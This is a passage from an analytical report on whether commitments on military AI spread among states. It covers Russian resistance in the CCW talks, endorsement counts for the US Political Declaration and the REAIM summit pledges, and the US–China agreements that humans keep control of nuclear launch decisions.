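Løvold openly favours a treaty, and he qualifies some of the Russian objections with "reportedly". But his account fits Russia's public position two months earlier, when it asked for a group that would only discuss the subject. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, which fits the change from "protocol" to "instrument". It is harder to say whether the United States would have accepted "negotiate", because once Russia had refused the word, American diplomats did not need to veto it themselves.

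The replacement verbs had already appeared in earlier mandates. In 2021 the previous review conference asked the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and the mandate for 2024–26 was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. Both passed by consensus, so Russia had already accepted these verbs. Anyone defending the existing order in a consensus body can reuse wording from earlier compromises, which nobody can easily call unreasonable. The new decision is still slightly stronger than the one from 2021, since the group now has to elaborate "an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, though states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

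The phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was even more familiar. The convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons". If Løvold's sources are right, Russia rejected words that come almost directly from the name of a treaty it belongs to, so it is very unlikely to have found them foreign. The words would have indicated that the new instrument should contain rules of the same kind as the convention's existing protocols.

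### Is resistance a sign of influence?

Russia and the United States spent a long night removing parts of the September report, even though it was not binding and its recommendations were "without prejudice" to future discussions. Governments do not usually send ten lawyers to argue over wording they consider harmless. One explanation is that the two countries expected the wording to be reused later with legal force.

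Türkiye expressed this concern openly. Just before the report's adoption, its delegate accepted the text but put several reservations on record, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye would read "must" in the report as referring only to obligations that each state already had. It did not accept that the provisions reflected customary law, which can bind states that never signed a treaty. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Türkiye tried to limit the effect of the wording, while Russia and the United States had some of it removed.

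The proposals clearly affected what these governments did in the talks, but this is not diffusion, because opposing a limit is not adopting it. Russia's resistance is better evidence that it thought a norm might become important than that it was starting to accept the norm.

Even this weaker reading could be wrong, because Russia may object to any new limit on weapons it wants, whoever proposes it and however they phrase it. It made similar complaints about other weapons when it called the treaty on cluster munitions "politicized" in 2017 and dismissed humanitarian worries about certain mines as "irrelevant and biased" in 2014. In November 2026 the head of its delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind, in which case the wording of the particular proposal made little difference.

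Russia's procedural objections support the same view, because they delay every proposal equally. In March 2022 Russia held up the expert group by opposing formal sessions and complaining that European sanctions were discriminatory. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar dispute that November, when Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers. The 2026 dispute was therefore at least the third in five years.

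However, Russia does not oppose every new rule. It has proposed a treaty against weapons in space, for example, and in Geneva it joined the consensus on the 2019 guiding principles and on the September report. It is more accurate to say that Russia refuses binding limits on autonomous weapons but will accept general statements that leave its choices open.

Russia is about equally likely to refuse whether it fears the effect of particular words or rejects all binding rules in this field, so a refusal is little evidence for one explanation over the other. Researchers would need cases in which the two explanations predict different behaviour.

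If Russia accepted a rule from China that it had refused from Austria, it would clearly matter to Russia who proposes a rule. The existing evidence mildly suggests that it doesn't. China supported a binding protocol in 2016 and a ban on use in 2018, and Russia continued to oppose both. But Russia may have doubted China's sincerity, because China defined the weapons so narrowly.

Another test would be for states to put the deleted requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" weapons, unchanged, into a technical manual that expressly could not serve as the basis for a treaty. If Russia accepted it there, fear of being bound would better explain its earlier refusal. If Russia refused again, it would seem to dislike the standard itself, or to distrust any promise that the manual would not lead to a treaty.

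Instructions from Moscow would be more direct evidence. A standing order to refuse all negotiations, written before Schialer's proposal, would show that his choice of words hardly mattered. Notes in which Russian lawyers analysed what "prohibitions and restrictions" might later require of the army would show that the wording did matter. Russian military regulations could also reveal influence not visible in the diplomacy, if they began to require the kind of testing or target review that Russia had refused to accept in Geneva.

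The American government has changed its position most. In 2024 it supported a UN resolution on military AI that Russia opposed. A year later it opposed a similar one and warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance of AI, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. A change of president explains this shift more simply than Russian influence does. The new president, who took office between the two resolutions, was sceptical of international rules on AI for his own reasons.

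## Did rivals join the American declaration and the summit pledges?

Neither China nor Russia had endorsed the Political Declaration by November 2024, 21 months after the United States published it. China endorsed a weaker pledge at the first REAIM summit on military AI, held the same week the declaration was published in February 2023, but it did not endorse the pledges from the next two summits. The United States did not endorse the 2026 pledge either. The American wording spread mainly among allies, who changed some of it, and the United States then adopted some of their changes.

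### From Pentagon principles to a declaration

Much of the declaration's wording comes from five ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. An advisory panel, the Defense Innovation Board, spent 15 months on them and consulted AI experts, defence leaders and the public, according to the U.S. Defense Department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. *A Closer Look*, a page by JAIC, the Pentagon's AI centre, explains that a reliable system has defined uses and passes tests within them, and a governable one lets people switch it off if it misbehaves.

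NATO's six principles of October 2021 closely resemble the Pentagon's. Both documents contain the twelve words "of such capabilities will be subject to testing and assurance within those", and their full testing clauses share 17 of 29 distinct two-word sequences (0.59). NATO acknowledged drawing on "Allied approaches", so it almost certainly borrowed from the Pentagon's text. It also made lawfulness a separate principle and asked for "appropriate human-machine interaction", a term familiar from the Geneva talks. But NATO decides by consensus and the United States is a member, so Washington had to approve the principles.

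The University of Pennsylvania's *Rules of Engagement* says Michael Horowitz, a professor there who was then on loan to the Pentagon, wrote the declaration. Steene and Jenks credit people in the defence and state departments "along with allies and partners". Their account is probably more complete, because Steene worked on the text and the university has a reason to stress its own professor's part.

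*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes the declaration as part of the "responsible AI" approach, which tries to make military AI safer without prohibiting any of it. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" because it competed with the campaign for a treaty. So China and Russia were refusing a text that campaigners considered far too weak.

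### What changed between February and November 2023

The February version listed twelve practices, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. The final version, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten. It asks states to take steps such as conducting legal reviews, having senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, training the people who use AI, giving each system a well-defined purpose and testing it throughout its life. Endorsing states also promise to carry out these measures, announce their commitment and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. The declaration doesn't ban any weapon or provide for inspections.

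| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Declaration, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" | "deliberate steps" | "proactive steps" |
| Human role | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "appropriate care" |
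| Records of how a system was made | "transparent and auditable" | Open to review | "auditable" | Transparent to and auditable by "relevant defense personnel" |
| Switching a system off | A required ability | One example of a response | A required ability | One example of a response |
| A military's own AI principles | Not covered | Not covered | "adopt, publish, and implement" | "adopt and implement" |

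The final text's clauses on bias and on deactivating systems moved from the Pentagon's wording toward NATO's. In February the United States used the Pentagon's twelve-word deactivation clause unchanged. The November version of that clause overlaps less with the Pentagon's (0.22) than with NATO's (0.31), and it takes the words "when such systems demonstrate unintended" from NATO's. The bias clause changed "deliberate" to "proactive", and that change probably came through NATO or from someone who knew its text.

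The United States also dropped its best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", between the February version of the declaration and the final one. American diplomats had defended the phrase in Geneva for years. The final text still mentions "context-informed judgments" by trained staff. The omission may have made the declaration easier to accept for governments that preferred "human control". Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, later agreed to help chair the declaration's working groups. Under its own terms, the declaration does not prejudice discussions elsewhere, so Austria could endorse it and still ask for a treaty in Geneva.

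Some other changes made the declaration less demanding. The final version dropped a clause on nuclear weapons and a suggestion that states discuss how to apply the practices to their arms exports. But it added a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, and a request that states consider using AI to protect civilians better.

No state had publicly endorsed the declaration when *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* went online on 30 October 2023. Two days later Vice President Harris announced more than 30 endorsements. American officials had presumably been negotiating the revisions with the governments they wanted to sign. If so, the United States adopted the commitment first but changed it to suit the states that followed, and the number of endorsements reflects American flexibility as well as influence.

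### How many states endorsed each text?

Published counts of the states endorsing the declaration differ slightly. Steene and Jenks write that Harris announced 32, while Lauren Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, gives 31, probably because only one of the counts includes the United States. It is also unclear whether the 45 states announced later that month include the United States, because the State Department (2023) wrote that the United States had "joined 45 endorsing states", which would make 46.

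Kahn counted 49 endorsers of the American declaration in January 2024. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), gives 54 that March, and the University of Pennsylvania found 58 on the State Department's website on 27 November. The November list includes Israel. The Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) said in September that Israel had not endorsed any of these texts, but both can be right if Israel joined that autumn.

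Reuters reported in the South China Morning Post (*US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*) that "more than 60" countries signed the first summit's Call to Action. The better figure is 57, because Javadi and Onderco and the legal journal's note both give it, and the note also names some countries missing from the list of signatories.

Sixty-one countries endorsed the 2024 summit's Blueprint for Action, according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Lee, in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, reports that 96 countries sent government representatives, so about 64 per cent of them endorsed it.

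Only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit in A Coruña endorsed the Pathways to Action, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). That report wrongly suggests that China had stayed out of the 2023 pledge. The number of endorsing states rose to 45 after the summit, according to the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

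| Text | Date of count | States | Share of 193 UN members | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | Feb 2023 | 57 | 30% | Yes | Yes | Not invited |
| Political Declaration | Nov 2023 | 45 | 23% | Yes | No | No |
| Blueprint for Action | Sept 2024 | 61 | 32% | Yes | No | No |
| Political Declaration | Nov 2024 | 58 | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Pathways to Action | 5 Feb 2026 | 35 | 18% | No | No | No |
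| Pathways to Action | Later in 2026 | 45 | 23% | No | No | No |

### The one-third threshold

Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point for a norm at one third of all states, which would now be 65 countries. None of these texts reached that number, though the Blueprint was only four short. Growth in support for the declaration also slowed, whereas in a norm cascade it would have sped up. The declaration gained about 45 endorsers in its first weeks and only 13 more in the following year.

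The threshold is rough, so a shortfall of four matters little. In May 1997, 60 of the UN's 185 members supported a landmine ban, the same 32 per cent share that endorsed the Blueprint in 2024. Support for the landmine ban then doubled in seven months, while the next REAIM text received 35 endorsements.

The result also depends on what counts as accepting the norm. A researcher who counted every state that had endorsed at least one of the three texts by the end of November 2024 would find at least 63. These are the 61 states that endorsed the Blueprint, China, which endorsed the Call to Action, and Israel, which endorsed the declaration. Two more states that had endorsed only one of the other texts would bring the total to one third of all states. The researcher could then conclude that the norm had reached its tipping point, even though no single text had been endorsed by a third of states.

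A total like this may mean little without the critical states. Sweijs and Romansky write that governments also look at which states have accepted a norm and whether those states are friends or enemies. Malawi, which Kahn mentions among the declaration's endorsers, may benefit from its own promise to test its military AI, but that promise does little to prevent an accident between American and Chinese drones. Preventing one would require both countries to test their systems properly, and only the United States endorsed the declaration.

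### Why the endorsements do not form one series

Governments were endorsing different texts, so the totals of 57, 61 and 35 do not show support for a single norm rising and then falling.

The REAIM (2023) Call to Action mostly asks governments to "acknowledge" or "recognise" points such as the need to assess risks. It also warns that armies may be at a disadvantage if they adopt AI too slowly. Its firmest promise is to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions. Kahn says it contained no substantial new measures.

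The REAIM (2024) Blueprint for Action covers weapons in more detail. It calls for measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", which combines "judgement" and "control", the two competing terms in Geneva. The Geneva chair also combined them two months later. He was a Dutch diplomat and the Netherlands co-hosted the summit, so the two texts may have influenced each other. The Blueprint also acknowledges the Political Declaration, and South Korean officials said the two documents shared much of their content, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*.

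The REAIM (2026) Pathways to Action gives more administrative detail. It recommends that states keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, include testing requirements in procurement and encourage the appointment of a national official for responsible military AI. Many of these recommendations are still mild. For example, states should "consider" risk assessments and explore visits to one another's facilities "where feasible and consistent with national security".

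Fewer governments may endorse a more detailed text even if none of them has changed its mind. In an invented example, 60 governments are willing to express concern about military AI, 50 of them would also promise to test it, and 35 of those would promise audit trails as well. If three successive summits each added one of these requests to the text, they would receive 60, 50 and 35 endorsements. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the 2026 process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli had warned at the 2024 summit that many countries might not want to take part if the process went "too fast, too soon".

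The lists also had different rules. The declaration stayed open for endorsement, so its total could keep growing. A summit's figure is usually the number of states that had endorsed by the final day, which may be too soon for some governments. The organisers did not invite Russia in 2023, so its absence was not a refusal.

### Reasons for staying out

In its official account of the 2026 summit, China does not explain why it refused to sign. In a translation in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, repeats several established Chinese positions, including human control of weapons and opposition to absolute military advantage. He also says the UN should play its "due role" and that China will not join an AI arms race.

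Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, writes in the same translation that China objected to vague principles such as "responsible use" and to the lack of any mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that developed the technology first. He argues that the rules might entrench Western dominance and that China needs room to develop its own military AI because it is still catching up. Beijing Daily is a Communist Party newspaper, so these arguments are probably acceptable to the authorities, but they are a journalist's analysis, not a government statement.

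The objection to vagueness doesn't fully explain China's record, because China endorsed the Call to Action, which was vaguer than the later texts and used the word "responsible" throughout. Chinese documents also call for a "responsible attitude" to military AI. Vague wording could still worry Beijing if it expected the United States and its allies to decide what was responsible. Sweijs and Romansky note that other critics have faulted both the Call and the American declaration for not defining "responsible".

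The Blueprint contained several new passages that China might have disliked: a reference to the American declaration, a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, and a call for measures to keep AI from "irresponsible actors". Chinese officials could have read the last as support for American restrictions on technology exports, although the Blueprint also says that such measures should not undermine fair access to civilian AI. No Chinese statement confirms that any of these passages determined China's decision.

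China had recommended in 2023 that countries work through the UN, and all three REAIM hosts were American allies. But China abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, so moving the subject to the UN was not enough to win its support. Chinese diplomats may prefer the Geneva talks, which are also part of the UN system but give China a veto.

The Carnegie Council article attributes the disagreement partly to democracies taking a more "values-driven approach" than authoritarian governments. This explanation does not fit the first summit well, since China endorsed the Call to Action while Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not. Refusing a pledge does not prove indifference either, as Chinese representatives at the 2024 summit privately expressed concern about Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

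Jin attributes the American refusal in 2026 to a wish to protect a technological lead and avoid writing rules with China. Jin's account is weak evidence of American motives, and the United States had promoted many similar measures until 2024. The change of president is a simpler explanation, as it is for the American votes at the UN. The wording of the 2026 text does not obviously explain the refusal, since it says that decision-support systems should not replace "human judgement", the Americans' preferred term, and never mentions "human control".

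The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which they want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing the limit whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both accepted it. The payoffs must satisfy

*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*

where *T* is what a state gets if only its rival accepts the limit, *R* is what it gets if both accept, *P* is what it gets if neither does, and *S* is what it gets if it accepts alone. With invented values of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a state gains by refusing whether its rival accepts (5 instead of 3) or refuses (1 instead of 0).

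Brekelmans's description fits a ban on a useful weapon better than it fits the summit's text. Suppose the limit is a rule about testing, and better-tested systems are worth 3 extra units to the army that has them. With those units added, a state that accepts the rule gets 6 if its rival also accepts and 3 if the rival refuses. A state that refuses gets 5 if its rival accepts and 1 if the rival also refuses. Accepting is better in both cases, so the dilemma disappears. Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, made a similar claim in 2020 when he said that the nation that successfully implemented AI principles would "lead in AI for many years".

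Some measures do have drawbacks, because thorough testing takes time and published policies can reveal weaknesses. A government may also sign for its reputation and then do little, which would explain why 35 countries signed despite a prisoner's dilemma.

### After the United States stepped back

Kahn had already criticised the United States for relying too much on its own example. The country adopted its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 but at first did little to persuade other governments to adopt similar policies, which she calls a "missed opportunity". In 2020 the Pentagon started a partnership for sharing good practice on military AI, but only 16 countries took part. The declaration was meant to reach more countries, and in March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries to plan three working groups.

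By February 2026 the United States had become much less active. Horowitz and Kahn report that it sent a substantially smaller delegation to A Coruña than to the previous summit, as did China. They suggest that REAIM take over some of the training work "previously done" under the declaration. They also argue that American unpredictability makes it harder for other governments to sign statements that a great power might oppose. Several delegates similarly told Reuters that uncertain relations between Europe and the United States made signing harder. Horowitz helped create the declaration, so he has a personal reason to regret its decline, but the delegates' accounts support his argument.

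Lower attendance explains only a small part of the fall from 61 endorsements to 35. If the 85 countries at the 2026 summit had endorsed its text at the 2024 rate, there would have been 54 endorsements, 19 more than there were. Ten more countries joined later, which reduced the gap to nine. The American retreat, the more detailed text and slow decisions by governments could all have contributed to the gap, but the totals don't show how much each one did.

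In 2023 Wang listed ten leading countries in AI development that had endorsed the declaration: Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea. All ten appear on Spain's list for the 2026 text. They had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration but did not follow it out of REAIM, which suggests that they supported the norm for their own reasons or had come to do so.

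Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing from the Spanish list: the United States, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. The three Baltic states and Poland border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. They may have wanted to avoid annoying Washington, or been reluctant to restrict their own forces so close to a likely enemy. Finland and Norway also border Russia, but they endorsed the text.

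Votes in the UN General Assembly changed much less. The United States supported the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed its successor a year later, joining its rival Russia, which opposed both. Votes in favour fell only from 166 to 164, and votes against rose from 3 to 6. If many governments had been following the American position, support should have fallen by far more.

The United States made the same reversal on the Assembly's two resolutions on military AI in general. The 2026 REAIM text mentions both resolutions but not the Political Declaration, which the Blueprint had acknowledged less than two years earlier.

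A vote for a resolution is weaker evidence of a commitment than an endorsement is. The 164 votes in 2025 came from 85 per cent of UN members, far above the one-third threshold, but governments vote on many resolutions every autumn and often repeat what they did the year before. A new summit pledge requires a new decision, so an uncertain government can wait. This may be why endorsements fell sharply when the United States retreated, while the votes barely changed.

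## Did early promises about nuclear launch decisions bring China to agree?

China's agreement in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons is the best candidate for a case where a rival followed an earlier AI commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises two years before, and American officials had asked China to match them. But China's promise was narrower than theirs, and Chinese leaders had probably never wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war.

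### What the first adopters promised

In a June 2022 policy on military AI, Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. The following month the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In October the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action. In the joint paper, the three governments called such control long-standing policy, so they were announcing a limit they already observed.

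The word "informing" makes the joint 2022 promise much broader than a promise about the launch decision alone, because it also covers critical steps leading up to that decision. Suppose software combines radar and satellite data and indicates to a president that missiles will land in twelve minutes. The president still decides whether to fire back, but if no analyst has time to check the software's conclusion, humans don't control a step that was critical to informing that decision.

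The United States put the joint paper's clause almost word for word into the first version of its Political Declaration, in February 2023, and removed it from the final version that November. Most of the states it wanted to endorse the declaration have no nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had already made the promise, so the clause would have added little. Because the final version lacked the clause, China's refusal to endorse it is not evidence of China's view of nuclear launch decisions.

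### The route to Lima

By then the United States was pursuing the promise separately. In a June 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out plans for a global accord to bar AI from ever authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision loop, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

In November 2023, Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* reported that Chinese officials showed signs of being receptive, particularly to renouncing AI command of nuclear weapons. But when Biden and Xi met that month in Woodside, California, they agreed only to hold talks on AI.

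Officials and experts from the two countries held those talks in Geneva in May 2024, without significant results. The same month Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American, British and French promises. In July China suspended its arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse the REAIM summit's Blueprint for Action, which repeated the broad clause from 2022. On 16 November Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

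A reporter asked Sullivan that day how China's position had changed since it refused the summit text. He would not speak for Beijing, but said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House transcript.

Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says this was because Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risks, and because agreeing would separate China from Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sullivan has an obvious interest in making his achievement look difficult, but more than 17 months did pass between his speech and the Lima meeting.

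| Date | Text | What humans must control | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | American, British and French paper | All actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | No matching promise |
| Feb 2023 | Political Declaration, first version | The same | Did not endorse |
| Nov 2023 | Political Declaration, final version | No nuclear clause | Did not endorse |
| Sept 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | The same as in 2022 | Did not endorse |
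| Nov 2024 | American and Chinese readouts from Lima | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Agreed |
| Sept 2026 | Chinese readout from Washington | AI in general | Xi's own statement |
| Nov 2026 | Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | Humans "involved" in major military operations | Agreed, according to Bessent |

### Who supplied the words?

No published record shows who drafted the nuclear sentence, but the Americans probably did. Sullivan had announced the aim, the State Department had publicly asked for the promise, and Sullivan later wrote about the idea as an American proposal. The words "maintain human control" also appear in the 2022 joint paper, although the two clauses containing them share only three of 24 distinct two-word sequences.

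China may have insisted on leaving out "informing and executing". Two months earlier, it had refused a summit text that contained those words, though that text also contained several other passages it might have disliked. However, Sullivan's plan of June 2023, as the newspaper described it, already concerned only the authorisation of nuclear use, so the Americans may have offered the narrower wording from the start.

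The next sentence of the American readout seems to have come from China, though the one before it was probably American. In it, the White House said the two leaders stressed the need to develop AI "in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". China had been asking for this in almost the same words since 2021.

The first readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits the one on military AI and the American line about addressing the risks of AI. Less than four hours later, the ministry published a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which included both. An editor may leave a sentence out of a readout simply to be brief, though anyone who had read only the first text might have concluded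 that Beijing rejected those lines.

The sentence about nuclear launch decisions does not mention AI, though both governments put it in a paragraph about AI. Chinese state media made the connection explicit: Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) says the leaders want "human control, instead of AI," over the decision. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, instead connected the sentence with Russia's nuclear threats. Some readers may therefore have seen it mainly as two nuclear powers distancing themselves from a third.

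Each government published its own account and neither signed anything, although Sullivan calls the result a joint statement. China used nearly the same words as the United States without endorsing an American document, which may have made agreement easier.

### The summits of 2026

Sullivan admitted in Lima that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would keep to the understanding. Official talks on AI resumed only in 2026. Asia Times (2026) describes plans, first reported in July, for the two governments' first official AI dialogue under Trump, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side.

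When Xi visited Washington in September, each side's readout emphasised its own proposal. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that American officials had suggested a dialogue and a way to notify each other of AI incidents. The White House fact sheet announced both, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed them. The Chinese readout included the sentence "AI must be kept under human control". Neither Lonergan nor Berkowitz mentions a similar promise in the White House fact sheet.

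The omission alone would prove little, given what happened to the Chinese readout in 2024. But Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Human control was therefore probably Xi's message in September and not a joint position.

Washington came closer to it in a speech Bessent gave on 10 November. He said the two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A longer version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that he also expected them to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Bessent used the traditional American term, "human judgment", where Xi says "human control".

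Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and the main reported result on AI is the understanding that Bessent described on television the next day. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," he said, according to AsiaOne, adding that competition over AI would not affect this. His wording would cover a nuclear strike, but it sets a low standard, because a general who approved a plan would be "involved" even if software then chose every target.

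The Chinese account of the meeting does not confirm Bessent's claim. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", while Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The report mentions no agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The reported understanding is therefore much weaker evidence than the Lima statement, which both governments published.

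If the Shenzhen understanding is real, Xi's earlier appeals for human control may have influenced it. The US had already adopted Xi's language once that year. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* points out that after Trump visited Beijing in May, the White House fact sheet used Xi's new phrase "constructive strategic stability" to describe the relationship. But Pentagon policy already required human judgment, so Xi's appeals may have had no effect on the understanding.

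### Russia's position and the vote at the United Nations

Russia has been harder to persuade than China. It did not join the three Western nuclear powers in their 2022 promise and, according to Sullivan, resisted similar language elsewhere. It may have objected to the countries making the promise as much as to the promise itself, since they were arming Ukraine by then. Russia might also dislike questions about its own automation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

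Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way talks on 19 November 2026, also in Shenzhen. They discussed nuclear arms and the war in Ukraine for more than an hour, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). A three-way promise on nuclear launches would have been a natural next step after Lima, but AI was not among the meeting's headline subjects.

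In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. About 115 states supported it, fewer than ten opposed it and more than 40 abstained. The United States and Russia both voted against it. The United States had spent 17 months persuading China to promise human control over nuclear launch decisions, and had succeeded about a year before the vote.

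The Trump administration also opposed the General Assembly's other resolutions on military AI that autumn, so its vote probably had more to do with the forum than with nuclear policy, and doesn't mean the United States wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution was also broader than the Lima statement. A command and communications system includes the sensors, networks and software that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders, and armies want AI in many of these. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems to process information faster.

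If the United States could vote against a text on AI in nuclear command while still believing that humans should make launch decisions, China could have refused the summit text in September 2024 while believing the same. That refusal is therefore poor evidence that China changed its mind about nuclear launches in the following two months.

### Why did China agree?

Chinese leaders almost certainly already agreed that humans should control nuclear launch decisions. China had said since 2021 that weapons must be under human control, without exempting nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders also prefer centralised command, which makes them unlikely to hand launch decisions to a machine. Sullivan concedes that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who wanted AI to control nuclear weapons.

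A shared interest can't explain the timing, though. China had the same interest in July 2022, when the Western powers made their promise, and at Woodside, where it would not yet put the principle in writing. It agreed only after more than a year of American requests.

The early promises probably made those requests reasonable. Beijing could easily have objected if Washington had asked for a promise that the United States had not made itself. The three governments had also shown that a nuclear power could make the promise without changing its forces or admitting inspectors. But the example alone did not persuade China, which made no matching promise in the ten months before Sullivan's speech and agreed only after long private negotiations. Persistent diplomacy seems to have mattered more than the Western powers going first.

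There are also signs of a bargain. The readout combined an American sentence on nuclear weapons with a Chinese one on military AI. Earlier in 2024, each government had co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI, and both readouts mention this just before the nuclear sentence. Each side could therefore show that the other had supported something it wanted.

China does not seem to have received a larger concession, if it asked for one. Xi complained in Lima about American limits on technology exports, and Sullivan told reporters the same day that the limits would stay until the end of Biden's term. China may have settled for calmer relations before a new president took office. That would help explain why it agreed at Biden's last meeting with Xi, but no Chinese source says so.

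The promise also required little of China. It did not have to scrap any weapons or accept inspections, and the narrow wording leaves it free to use AI in early warning, in planning and even in recommending a response. A government that secretly planned to automate its launches could have made the same promise at little risk, so under the theory of costly signals the United States learned almost nothing about China's nuclear systems from it. But a promise that requires little can still take time to secure. Sullivan writes that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit", and breaking with Russia's position had a diplomatic downside.

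Whether China "followed" depends on whether the question is about its words or its conduct. Suppose Western promises and American pressure raised the chance of China making this statement by the end of 2024 from 10 to 50 per cent, and the chance of it keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches from 98 to 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but it is plausible that the promises and pressure influenced what China said much more than what it does.

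### Confidence-building measures, not arms control

A promise that hardly changes anyone's behaviour may still be useful as a confidence-building measure. Lonergan uses this term for voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that neither starts or escalates a conflict by accident. She argues that the September 2026 arrangements are confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they don't limit anyone's AI, change the balance of power, or include verification or enforcement.

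In Lima, Sullivan made a similar distinction between arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, and nuclear risk reduction, which covers a wider set of practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He described the AI statement as a starting point for risk reduction. He also denied that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He wanted to address the risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in these fields.

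On this view, the Lima statement succeeds if it makes later talks easier or helps each government interpret what the other does, so critics who complain that it has no inspections are judging it by the wrong standard. Sullivan gives good reasons for starting so modestly. Inspectors can't easily count algorithms, as they can missiles, or tell what an algorithm can do. The same AI model might help both a chemist and a targeting officer. And in the United States private companies develop the technology, so the government can't negotiate over it as it would over its own warheads.

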